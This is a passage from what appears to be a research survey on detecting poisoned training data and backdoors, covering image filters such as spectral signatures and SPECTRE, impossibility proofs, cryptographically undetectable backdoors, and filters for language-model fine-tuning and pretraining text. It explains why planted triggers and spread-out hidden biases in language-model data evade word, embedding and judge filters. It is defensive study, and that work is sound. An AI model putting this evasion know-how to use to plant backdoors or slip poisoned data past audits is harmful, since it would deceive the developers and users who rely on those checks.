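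In a uniform class, where ordinary images have a variance of 0.5 in every direction, the total variance along the planted direction is about 1.7, far more than in any other direction. The filter deletes 375 images. If both groups are bell-shaped, these include practically all 250 planted images and about 125 ordinary ones. The filter succeeds even though Δ² is only 25, below the 60 needed for the sufficient condition to guarantee success.

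Now suppose the class consists of two equally common subtypes whose averages are 6 apart, in a direction perpendicular to the planted one. Each subtype's average lies 3 from the middle, which adds 3² = 9 to the variance in that direction. The direction of greatest variance now runs between the subtypes, with a variance of 9.5, compared with 1.7 for the planted direction. If the planted images lie midway between the subtypes, they get some of the lowest scores in the class, so the filter deletes 375 ordinary images and no planted ones, and the planted share rises from 5% to 5.4%. If the planted images are divided between the subtypes in the same way as the ordinary ones, the filter deletes about 19 of the 250 planted images, which is no better than chance. For the guarantee to hold, Δ would now have to be about 34.

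The planted shift is the same in both classes, so the failure comes from the filter's assumption that the direction of greatest variance is the suspicious one.

Tran and colleagues tried to produce this failure by merging the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10 into a single class called pets. In eight runs with planted cars labelled as pets, the filter removed every planted image. Chen and colleagues got a similar result when they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9, sorting about 99.9% of images correctly. They suggest that a network does not need to distinguish cats from dogs when both have the same label, so it brings them closer together. It still has to distinguish cars from pets, and the planted cars still somewhat resemble other cars.

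The dangerous subtypes are those whose features remain far apart inside the network. A person can't reliably identify them by looking at the pictures, because variety in the pictures can differ from variety in the features.

### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that natural variation often hides planted images, even in ordinary CIFAR-10 classes. Ordinary images commonly varied little along the planted direction, while other directions had much larger variance. In one experiment with 125 planted images, the attack worked on 63% of test images with no defense and on 83% after the spectral filter. The filter had deleted ordinary images and left a higher concentration of planted ones, as in the example with two subtypes.

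Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the data so that ordinary images have the same variance in every direction. In the two-subtype example, whitening reduces the variance in the subtype direction from 9.5 to 1. It also increases the planted shift from 5 to about 7.1, so the planted images add 2.4 to the variance in the direction of the shift instead of 1.2. That direction now has the most variance, so the filter removes the planted images as it did in the uniform class. In general, whitening replaces Δ² with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, the quantity that determines the power of the ideal test for normal data.

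To whiten the data, the defender needs the covariance of the ordinary images alone, but has only a mixture. Using the covariance of the mixture would defeat the purpose, because it would scale down the planted direction along with the rest. As *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) points out, all directions then have equal variance and the top one is essentially random. SPECTRE avoids this with a robust estimate, one that a small planted fraction can't distort much. The whole procedure is:

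1. Keep only the k directions in which the class varies most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the ordinary images robustly.
3. Whiten all the images with those estimates.
4. Score each whitened vector h by hᵀQh / Tr(Q), where the matrix Q gives more weight to directions that still have excess variance.
5. Delete the highest-scoring images, one and a half times the expected number of planted ones.

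The weighting in step 4 is a compromise between measuring a vector's total length, which includes many irrelevant directions, and measuring only the widest direction, which misses planted images that differ in several directions. In one test with 250 planted images, this weighting left 30 in the data, compared with 69 for total length and 97 for the widest direction alone.

Hayase and colleagues also tested all three filters on attacks whose planted images have labels that would look correct to a person checking them. The table shows how many planted images each filter removed in one such attack. Each filter could delete at most 1.5 times as many images as were planted, which put activation clustering at some disadvantage because it normally deletes a whole cluster.

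| Planted images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| 62 | 0 | 5 | 62 |

Halving the number of planted images took the spectral filter from complete success to almost complete failure. The variance formula predicts such a sharp change. With Δ unchanged, halving ε roughly halves the variance that the planted images add. Once that added variance drops below the natural maximum, the filter uses a different direction.

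The robust estimate accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In another attack with 250 planted images, the procedure removed 248. With an ordinary covariance estimate it removed 105, and without whitening it removed 2.

SPECTRE still has to estimate the background from limited data. Each CIFAR-10 image had 4,096 features, and each class had only 5,000 clean images, far too few for a robust estimate of the full covariance. The procedure therefore keeps only k directions. If k is too small, the planted direction may be left out, but if k is too large, the data includes directions in which ordinary images have long tails, and the robust estimate fails. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of planted images on average but none in the worst case. Choosing k automatically raised these figures to 98.2% and 87.1%.

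### A uniform dataset and a diverse one

Few studies run the same filters on datasets that differ clearly in diversity. Tamang (2026) did so in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, using small chest X-rays, which look much alike, and CIFAR-10, whose classes range from frogs to trucks. Tamang used the same trigger and network design for both, and planted images made up 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set.

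At the same 10% rate, planted images made up 28% of the target class in the X-rays but 50% in CIFAR-10, because the target classes differ in size. The X-rays have only two classes, and the target class holds a quarter of the data, while each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth.

Tamang measured the spectral filter's AUROC, the probability that a random planted image scores higher than a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Even a perfect filter couldn't reach 1, because Tamang ranked images within each class, so every clean class has its own top-ranked images. The table includes the highest possible AUROC, calculated from the class sizes.

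| Dataset | Planted share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible | Planted images flagged by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| X-rays | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| X-rays | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |

The spectral filter was almost perfect on the X-rays at every rate. It never did that well on CIFAR-10, where it did worse with a 9% planted share than it did on X-rays with 28%. The different planted shares therefore don't explain the whole gap.

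Both filters' failure when half the class is planted probably comes from the proportion of planted examples and has little to do with diversity. Tamang doesn't explain why the spectral filter fails at 50%, but the reason may be geometric. The class average lies midway between the planted and clean groups, so both are the same distance from it and their squared scores tie. Clustering failed because Tamang's version, to limit false alarms, flags a cluster only if it contains at most 35% of its class, so it flagged nothing at this setting.

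The false alarms on clean data are more suggestive. Clustering flagged no X-rays in any of five training runs. On CIFAR-10, it flagged none of the 50,000 images in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 in the other two. Tamang thinks visual subclasses or near-duplicate pictures might be responsible. That would make this a real case of a filter finding natural subtypes, but nobody has checked. The datasets also differ in size and number of classes, so the comparison supports an effect of diversity but doesn't isolate it.

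*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) studied datasets condensed into a few synthetic images. SPECTRE detected planted items in a set of house-number digits but could not separate them from the rest in CIFAR-10.

### How much clean data the filters delete

A defender who doesn't know which class is the target has to apply the spectral filter to all of them. If the defender expects at most 500 planted images, the algorithm of Tran and colleagues deletes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes. At least 7,000 of the 7,500 deleted images are clean, or 14% of the clean data. In their experiments, the retrained networks still classified 92% to 93% of normal test images correctly, about the same as a network trained on clean data. SPECTRE deletes fewer clean images because it first identifies the target class and filters only that class. Hayase and colleagues report that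 it picked the right class for every attack that worked on more than a third of test images.

Some newer filters delete far more data. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) compared several on CIFAR-10. FLARE reduced the success rate of four backdoor attacks to about 10% or less, but it also reduced accuracy on normal images from about 95% to between 46% and 55%. EPIC was tested in one set of experiments against attacks that used no trigger and aimed to misclassify a single chosen image. It discarded about 20,000 of the 50,000 training images but caught fewer than 100 of the 500 planted ones.

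### Planted images that barely stand out

In Han and colleagues' comparison, four backdoor attacks each planted 500 plausibly labelled images in one CIFAR-10 class. Activation clustering cut the success rate of one attack from 91% to 4% but left the other three almost unchanged, at 89% to 94%. SPECTRE left the four at 12%, 56%, 76% and 90%. The ordinary images and the number planted were the same throughout, so the background alone can't explain these differences, which also depend on how far the planted images' representations shift inside the network.

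When very few images are planted, a wide spread in the scores of ordinary images can hide them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, planted 20 images in CIFAR-10 and tested PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector designed for attacks with plausible labels. PoisonSpot tracks how each image influences the network's parameters during training, rather than using last-layer activations. It compares this influence with that of known clean images and scores each image from near 0 (normal) to near 1 (suspicious).

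Many clean images scored between 0.4 and 0.95, so the 20 planted ones did not stand out. PoisonSpot flagged one of the 20 planted images (5%) and 73.84% of the clean ones. Flagging images at random at the same overall rate would have caught about 15 of the 20. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the large variation among clean scores. The result covers one detector and one dataset and comes from a paper that proposes an attack, but the mechanism is the same as in the simpler filters. In the worked example, 20 planted images in a class of 5,000 would add only 0.1 to the variance, while 250 would add 1.2.

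An adversary who knows that a filter relies on latent separability can also reduce that separation inside the network. One of several replies from defenders is that hiding this way has drawbacks. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in the images, the internal activations and the network's parameters, using four image datasets. Attacks designed to reduce separation in the activations were less reliable. With 0.3% of the data planted, one of them worked on 92% of test images in CIFAR-10 but on 3% or fewer in each of the other three datasets. No family of attacks left small traces in all three places.

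This suggests that defenders should combine detectors that check different places. But several of the measurements compare normal images with versions that carry the trigger, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. These measurements show that traces exist, but not that a defender can find them.

Another approach is to give the filter verified examples. Han and colleagues supplied 20 clean images and two planted ones, then flagged any image that resembled the planted examples more than the clean ones. This cut the success rates of the four backdoor attacks to between 13% and 46% while keeping accuracy on normal images at 93% or higher. The method requires someone to have already found two planted images.

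Khaddaj and colleagues regard a trigger as one more feature of the data, so they drop the assumption of latent separability. They assume that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the network's predictions, and they flag the training examples that contain it. An adversary can't easily violate this assumption by weakening the trigger, because that also makes the backdoor less effective.

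## Triggers that look like ordinary rare features

Khaddaj and colleagues stopped searching for outliers because a trigger doesn't have to be one. To show this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and kept the label "cat". A network trained on the result is more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appears on something else, so the hat works as a trigger. Yet every label is correct, and an honest collection in which cats happened to wear hats could produce the same association.

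Their other example involves no adversary. Networks trained on unaltered ImageNet respond so strongly to tennis balls that adding a small one to another picture can change the prediction to "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues ask why a detector should flag the feature in one example and not the other.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Natural backdoors, which arise in training without any tampering, are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* describes a search of 56 models downloaded from the internet, mostly image classifiers. The goal was to find single changes that would redirect the predictions for most inputs without changing how a person would interpret them. The search found 315 such changes, with at least one in every model, while existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 94% of test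 images to the same wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews, the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of them.

The main cause seems to be the training data. Triggers computed from three networks usually worked on other networks trained on the same images, often more than 70% of the time.

These results make it hard to infer tampering from a network's behaviour. *EX-RAY* (2021) introduced a method for telling planted backdoors from natural ones, because natural triggers can cause many false warnings. But a computed patch need not appear in any training image, so its existence doesn't show that planted training examples resemble ordinary ones.

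In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ranked the images in CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, by how isolated they were and checked the top of the list by hand. They found similar birthday-cake pictures with the same caption occurring 798 times, about 0.03% of the data. From a network trained on CC3M, they recovered a cake-like pattern that redirected 92% of test images. A pattern recovered from a publicly released model trained on a larger, related collection redirected 99%. Apparently nobody intended this. The cake pictures differ from planted examples only in their history, which a detector can't access.

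### What the argument proves

Written out as premises, the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues is roughly this:

1. A detector receives a dataset, but no record of how each item got there.
2. If the defender assumes nothing about ordinary data or about the attack, any dataset that an adversary could produce could also have arisen honestly.
3. A detector treats identical datasets identically.
4. Therefore, without some assumption, no detector can flag the poisoned datasets and clear the honest ones.

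The mixture formula gives the same result. If the background P can be any distribution, then (1 − ε)P + εQ is itself a possible background. A clean collection drawn from it has the same distribution as a poisoned collection drawn from P, so the total variation distance between them is zero.

The argument is valid, but its second premise ignores that real defenders know something about what honest data looks like. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a dataset have a small red square in the corner and all of them carry the same label. An honest source could conceivably produce such a dataset, but few people who saw it would believe that one had. Some triggers also have no natural counterpart. In the search through normally trained models for a natural version of one planted trigger, a slight elastic warping of the whole image, the best warps redirected only 32% of images on average.

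Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a result that holds even when the defender knows P exactly. They require one detector to work for every pair of P and Q whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. If the number of possible items is infinite, any such detector has a worst-case error of 50%, the same as guessing. For images the size of those in CIFAR-10, with β = 0.001 and a permitted error of 10%, the detector would need at least 10^3697 training images.

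Suppose ordinary images are spread evenly over all possible arrangements of pixels, and planted images come from a particular 0.1% of those arrangements. The two distributions barely overlap, so a defender who knew which 0.1% it was could easily detect the planted images. Without that knowledge, the defender can't tell planted images from ordinary ones until the sample starts to contain repeats.

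Natural photographs are very different from evenly spread pixels, and real adversaries don't choose from every conceivable Q. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that detection can work in specific scenarios. Their theorem rules out a universal detector, and it's a good reason to distrust any defence without a stated assumption.

Knowing how wide a gap separates the clean classes can be enough to detect planted examples. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. If the clean data leaves some directions unused, an adversary can put a trigger there, and the classifier will fit both the clean and the planted examples perfectly. But if the trigger moves examples by no more than the distance from the boundary to the nearest clean example, and there are enough planted examples, no boundary can keep the clean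 classes' gap and still fit all the data. A learner that knows the gap can therefore detect the contamination from the failure to fit. The paper also shows that in some settings no backdoor attack can succeed, because the classifier has no spare capacity to memorise one.

Detectors have also caught realistic attacks in very diverse data. Huang and colleagues planted triggers in CC3M at poison rates between 0.01% and 0.1% and trained CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. They drew random batches of 1,024 images and compared each image's distance to its 16th-nearest neighbour with the same distance for its neighbours. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a planted image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch. Even at 0.1%, its batch contains about one other planted image on average, so its 16th-nearest neighbour is almost certainly an ordinary image. That neighbour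 is far away because the trigger dominates the planted image's representation.

With one network design, these local scores ranked a random planted image above a random ordinary one at least 97% of the time for all ten attacks. With another design, the figure fell to about 71% for an attack that left the captions unchanged. The attacks predated the detector, so their designers had not tried to evade it. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a diverse background is enough to hide a trigger. The detector also relies on planted images being locally isolated, and the same score led the researchers to the accidental cakes.

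### Four assumptions behind existing defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort earlier defences by what they take for granted.

| Assumption | Typical defence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Planted and ordinary examples separate inside the network | Filters on the network's activations | An adversary who knows the filter can reduce the separation |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Searches for triggers of that form | An adversary can use another form, such as a hat |
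| Planted examples do not help the network classify clean ones | Filters that keep groups of examples that help one another | Planted examples with plausible labels can help |
| Features with many examples are enough for good accuracy | Separate networks trained on different parts of the data, so that a few planted examples affect few of them | Many useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers few planted examples unless accuracy drops |

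Trigger size is a particularly weak clue. *EX-RAY* notes that natural triggers can be small and planted ones can be as large as any natural object. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) searches existing image collections for everyday objects that could serve as triggers. It cites earlier work in which defences failed against physical objects used as triggers, possibly because such objects don't behave as the defences expect a trigger to.

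### The trigger as the strongest feature

To make their own assumption precise, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, Khaddaj and colleagues define strength in steps.

- A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as containing a hat. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property.
- The output function g(k) measures how well a network handles the feature after seeing it k times. To compute it, train networks on random subsets of the data and keep those whose subset contained exactly k supporting examples. Then average their output on supporting examples that they didn't train on. The output is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class.
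- The k-strength is s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more supporting example.

A rare dog breed is a strong feature, because each additional photograph helps the network recognise the others. Sky is a weak one.

Let p be the number of planted examples and α the share of the dataset in each random subset. The assumption is that the trigger's strength at k = αp exceeds that of every other feature with p supporting examples. The justification is that a backdoor fails when k is 0 and works when k is p, so g must rise somewhere between those values.

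It doesn't necessarily rise at αp, though. In one experiment, 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images) was planted, and each subset held half the data. The networks fully learned the trigger from the roughly 1,250 planted images in each subset, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was essentially zero. Using subsets with 30% of the data solved the problem.

The detection algorithm estimates the strength of many possible features at once:

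1. Train a large number of networks on random subsets. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 for each experiment.
2. For each example z, fit a linear formula that predicts the output on z from which training examples were present. The formula gives every training example a weight, which measures its influence on z.
3. Look for a group whose members influence one another strongly. For each z in the group, take the average weight of the group's members minus the average weight of everything else. The mean of these differences approximates the strength of whatever feature the group shares.
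4. Finding the best group exactly is too slow, so start from a random group and keep swapping members in and out while the total improves. Repeat this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. Score each example by how often it ends up in a group, giving small groups more weight, and delete the highest scorers.

If the trigger is stronger than every rival by a large enough margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the best group of size p consists of exactly the planted examples. The swapping procedure in step 4 isn't guaranteed to find that group.

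The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 1.5% to 10% of the data planted. Deletion removed 10% of the training set, or 20% in the experiment with the saturated trigger. The table gives the retrained networks' accuracy on test images carrying the trigger. Without a trigger, accuracy was about 87% before any filtering.

| Defence | Four attacks with false labels | Four attacks with plausible labels |
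|---|---|---|
| None | 11–50% | 42–76% |
| Activation clustering | 11–49% | 51–83% |
| Spectral signatures | 13–78% | 72–86% |
| Inverse self-paced learning | 85–86% | 71–86% |
| Feature strength | 83–85% | 84–85% |

Feature strength was the only method that worked in all eight cases. Inverse self-paced learning, which relies on planted examples not helping clean ones, did slightly better against false labels but fell to 71% on one attack with plausible labels, as the table of assumptions would suggest. Feature strength lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, more than inverse self-paced learning did. Training 100,000 small networks is feasible for CIFAR-10, but nobody could train that many large language models.

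### When a natural feature is stronger

A diverse dataset can violate the assumption if it contains a small group of examples that resemble one another, look unlike everything else and share a label. The network predicts the label of such examples poorly until it is trained on one of them, and then its predictions for the group improve quickly.

Suppose adding 50 photographs of a rare dog breed to the training set raises the network's output on them from −3 to 4, an average strength of 0.14. Suppose an adversary also plants 50 images with plausible labels, which the network can partly classify without the trigger. If adding these images raises the output on them only from 1 to 4, their average strength is 0.06, and the algorithm will probably select the dog photographs instead. A dataset with more small groups like this is more likely to contain at least one with a higher average strength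 than the planted images. A very diverse dataset can avoid this problem if its variety is smooth, or if all its groups are much larger than p.

Khaddaj and colleagues answer that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the planted one. That is a fair reply if the goal is a network without easily exploited shortcuts, but it doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data, or a defender who can delete only a limited number of examples. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 2.3 million CC3M pairs that Huang and colleagues obtained would include about 230 planted ones, less than a third of the number of birthday cakes.

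The experiments don't show how often this happens. CIFAR-10's classes are all large, and the trigger was the strongest feature even when the labels were plausible. A collection with thousands of small groups would be a much harder test.

### The cost of deleting rare examples

A defender could delete every strong rare feature, planted or not, but many of them are useful. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Vitaly Feldman, 2019) explains why with its long-tail theory. When a subgroup has only one or two training examples, a network can learn about it only by memorising them, which means it gets each one right if it trained on that example and probably wrong otherwise. If the data contains many such subgroups, the network has to memorise a lot to reach near-optimal accuracy.

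A mislabelled example also has to be memorised. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, concludes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare subgroups. They differ only later, when the useful ones help the model with new inputs.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) tested the theory by removing memorised examples from three image datasets, including ImageNet. This reduced test accuracy more than removing the same number of examples at random.

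The result on CC3M was different. Huang and colleagues deleted the most isolated 10% of a poisoned copy and retrained the model, after which most attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. Much of what they deleted was probably junk, such as placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available" that still had the original captions. Deletion may therefore reduce accuracy less in a raw web scrape than in a curated collection whose rare items are mostly genuine. The CC3M result also needs caution, because the model classified only about 17% of ImageNet pictures correctly to begin with, and average accuracy can hide losses on rare subjects.

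### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

A backdoor can also be undetectable for reasons unrelated to the variety of the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer for any input by altering the input slightly.

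"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" defines two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it by querying the classifier. The paper shows that any classifier can hide such a backdoor, using digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it even with the network's complete description. The paper proves that this is possible for certain simple networks with one hidden layer. To plant one, the company training the network uses the customer's data and the agreed algorithm unchanged, and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers.

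The white-box proof holds for any data distribution, so even a perfectly uniform dataset would not help the customer. An audit of the training data would find nothing, because the data contains no planted items. Spectral filters also fail. In one construction, the tampered numbers look like draws from a normal distribution except for a fine, regular pattern along a secret direction, and finding that pattern is as hard as solving certain lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on.

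The overlap limit, set by total variation distance, applies to every detector, however much computing power it has, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues rule out only efficient detectors. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) construct backdoored networks that are close to honest ones in total variation distance, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector. If the first layer compresses n input values to m, the distance is of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 0.1 when 10,000 values become 100.

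Their result covers deep networks, but only those with a fixed random first layer, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also does something different, giving its owner pairs of distinct inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues also criticize the lattice-based construction from 2022 because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides, which means a backdoor can be undetectable and still give its owner no special power.

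None of these proofs shows that poisoned training data is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted through data probably would not meet their white-box standard, because spectral filters can find some of them. Against a dishonest trainer, they recommend defences that don't depend on detection. A customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, or could average the classifier's answers over noisy copies of each input. Averaging works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too much noise makes the classifier less accurate.

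## Auditing the text that language models are trained on

Auditors of language model training data work mainly with the text itself. Most filters for backdoored images compare the pictures within one labelled class, but training text usually has no classes. Training a large model on a suspect corpus just to inspect its activations would also be far too expensive.

### Word counts, embeddings and judges

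Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, compared the main kinds of text filter on data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from prompts paired with answers. The simplest filter compares how often each word occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference set. For a word w, it computes

ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / (f_reference(w) + λ/N),

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and N is the size of the reference set. The term λ/N, with λ = 1, prevents a division by zero when the reference set lacks the word. The filter flags every example that contains a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold.

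Suppose both datasets contain a million words. A made-up word that occurs 100 times in the suspect data and never in the reference set has a ratio of 100. If "tea" occurs 60 times in the suspect data and 50 times in the reference set, its ratio is about 1.2. Many harmless words will have higher ratios than "tea" because the two datasets cover slightly different subjects. Draganov and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the filter flagged no more than 5% of the examples in another clean dataset.

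An embedding filter turns each text into a vector, using a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and then looks for outliers. Auditors can use the spectral and clustering methods developed for images, or an isolation forest, which scores an item by how few random splits of the data it takes to isolate it. The vectors mostly reflect subject and meaning, so a planted text about a common subject can easily look ordinary.

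The third kind of filter is a judge, a language model instructed to label suspicious examples. In the version that Draganov and colleagues used, the judge first reads up to 1,000 examples and lists themes that might indicate poisoning, then checks every example against the list. A judge has no explicit estimate of the background distribution, only what it learned about normal text in training. If the instructions describe a particular attack, the judge is closer to signature detection than to anomaly detection.

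Draganov and colleagues ran two versions each of the word filter and the judge. The basic versions had no information about the attack. The informed versions had more help than a real defender could expect. The word filter's reference set consisted of clean answers from the same source, and the judge received a full description of the attack and its target.

### An odd word and a spread-out bias

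One test dataset contained examples with a made-up trigger word. The others were short answers to everyday prompts, written by a model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The answers didn't openly refer to the favoured subject, but models fine-tuned on them often named it as their favourite. The table shows the share of examples that each filter flagged.

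| Examples | Word-frequency filter | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean short answers, basic filters | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Made-up trigger word, basic filters | 100% | 100% |
| Biased short answers, basic filters | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Biased short answers, informed filters | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |

Both filters caught every example with the made-up word. Even with full knowledge of the attack, both caught less than 6% of the biased answers, which is about the same rate at which the basic filters flagged clean answers. The basic judge flagged a smaller share of the biased answers than of the clean ones, perhaps because it draws up a new list of themes for each dataset. The answers it flagged included random passwords and a headline about an actor's death, which are unrelated to the bias.

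The word filter mostly picked out code formatting and similar oddities. The informed judge did a little better. In the data biased towards the United Kingdom, for example, it flagged an answer that gave tea and rain as two examples of a liquid. That might well be a trace of the bias, but many unbiased writers would also give tea as an example.

The informed judge could detect other kinds of planted examples. Draganov and colleagues gave it a codebook and 1,035 examples that carried messages in that code, mixed with 1,035 ordinary ones. It found all the coded examples and flagged no ordinary ones. In another dataset, where the planted examples named Israeli dishes, the informed judge caught all of them and the informed word filter caught none. In both cases, the planted examples had a property that a judge could check one example at a time, whereas most of the biased answers are what an unbiased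 writer would have written.

A typical biased answer is hardly more common among planted items than among ordinary ones, so a single answer gives only a little evidence of whether it was planted. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples to sort answers into five groups, one for clean answers and one for each of four biases. It classified roughly 30% to 40% of new answers correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

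Evidence too weak to identify individual biased answers can still reveal bias across a whole dataset. Suppose an informed judge flags 5.8% of biased answers and would flag 4% of clean answers to the same prompts. In a dataset of 52,000 answers, it would flag about 3,020 if they were biased and 2,080 if they were clean, and chance would move these totals by only about 45. Comparing the totals would give an auditor very strong evidence of a difference, even though deleting the flagged answers would leave 94% of the biased ones in place. The auditor would need clean answers from a similar source for the comparison, because an innocent difference in style could also change the total.

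Draganov and colleagues also tried four embedding filters: activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and an isolation forest. They tested each filter by fine-tuning a model on the data it kept. The bias survived every time, and the model named the favoured subject in 30% to 82% of its replies. Filters of this kind flag a minority that differs from the rest, but every answer in these datasets was planted, so there was no clean majority. The result is only weak evidence of how the filters would perform on a mixture of clean and planted answers.

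How open-ended the prompts were also mattered. Draganov and colleagues had a language model score each prompt by how many different answers would be acceptable. When they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 answers biased towards Catholicism, it named Catholicism more than half the time if the prompts were very open-ended, but less than 20% of the time if they were moderately open-ended. They suspect that open-ended prompts leave more room for the bias to affect the answer. A question about the capital of Spain has one correct answer, so a bias can't change the answer without causing a visible mistake. A request for a story has many acceptable answers, and a bias can influence which one the writer chooses without making it look odd.

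This result fits the idea that planted content is harder to detect against a varied background, which here is the range of normal answers to a given prompt. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiment measured how well the bias reached the model, not how well a filter could find it.

### A narrow subject is not enough

If diversity were the main obstacle, a dataset about a single subject should be easier to audit. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, added 100 planted examples to 5,040 solved mathematics problems. The planted examples were meant to make the fine-tuned model leak other contributors' questions.

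They tried three anomaly detectors for text, each on the prompts, the responses and the two together, and set each detector to flag the top 2%. They also tried a judge. Five of these ten filters found no planted examples. The best was a detector called CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like. It found 38.8% of the planted responses, and about 37% of what it flagged was planted. The judge found 4.1%, and only 1.7% of its flags were correct, which is about as good as picking examples at random.

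In one other setting, a detector that used only the prompts had a nominal true positive rate of 40%. But Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicates first, and the reported rates imply that only about five distinct planted prompts were left, of which the detector found two.

The planted examples were about mathematics, like everything else in the dataset, so their subject didn't give them away. But unlike ordinary responses, the planted responses posed problems instead of solving them, which is probably why the best detector looked only at responses. A simple rule might have found many more planted examples, but only a defender who had already thought of this difference would write it.

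So a dataset can be narrow in subject and still vary widely in the features a detector measures, such as length, notation and wording. The experiment doesn't rule out that a narrow subject helps detection, since Furukawa and Oprea didn't run the same filters on a broader dataset.

Filters can also miss planted texts by looking for the wrong kind of anomaly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the planted texts had lower perplexity than clean ones, meaning they were more predictable to a language model. In one collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for planted texts and 233 for clean ones. A filter that flagged the least predictable texts caught between 0% and 2.8% of the planted ones at a false positive rate of up to 5%. In two of the three datasets, a random planted text was more predictable than a random clean one over 90% of the time, so a filter that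 flagged the most predictable texts might have done well. A defender who doesn't know whether planted texts will be more or less predictable than clean ones can check both ends of the scale, which was only slightly less effective than checking the correct end in the earlier example with normal distributions.

A different weakness of clustering is that it can flag ordinary examples when nothing has been planted. *GradSentry* (2026) tested filters on clean fine-tuning data, and two clustering methods flagged many examples in several datasets. These methods may force some examples into an abnormal group even when no such group exists, much as k-means splits a clean class of images in two. *GradSentry*'s own filter, which examines how each example would change the model's parameters, raised fewer false alarms.

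### Planted text that passes ordinary quality filters

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses far more text than fine-tuning. Developers can rarely afford to run a judge over all of it, so they do much of the screening with quality filters that need little compute. Graf and colleagues tested filters like these and found that they barely distinguished planted comments from natural ones.

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with tools that opponents of AI already use. One tool serves deliberately faulty code to web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training. Of the code samples the researchers examined, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet a public filtering pipeline for code kept 93.6% of the tool's output, compared with 95.0% of real source code.

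The pipeline checks whether a file is formatted like code, not whether the code is correct. Planted and ordinary files overlap almost completely on the features it measures. Zhang and colleagues also studied the output of crawler traps, which generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time. A small change in formatting raised the share of this text that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the content was just as worthless.

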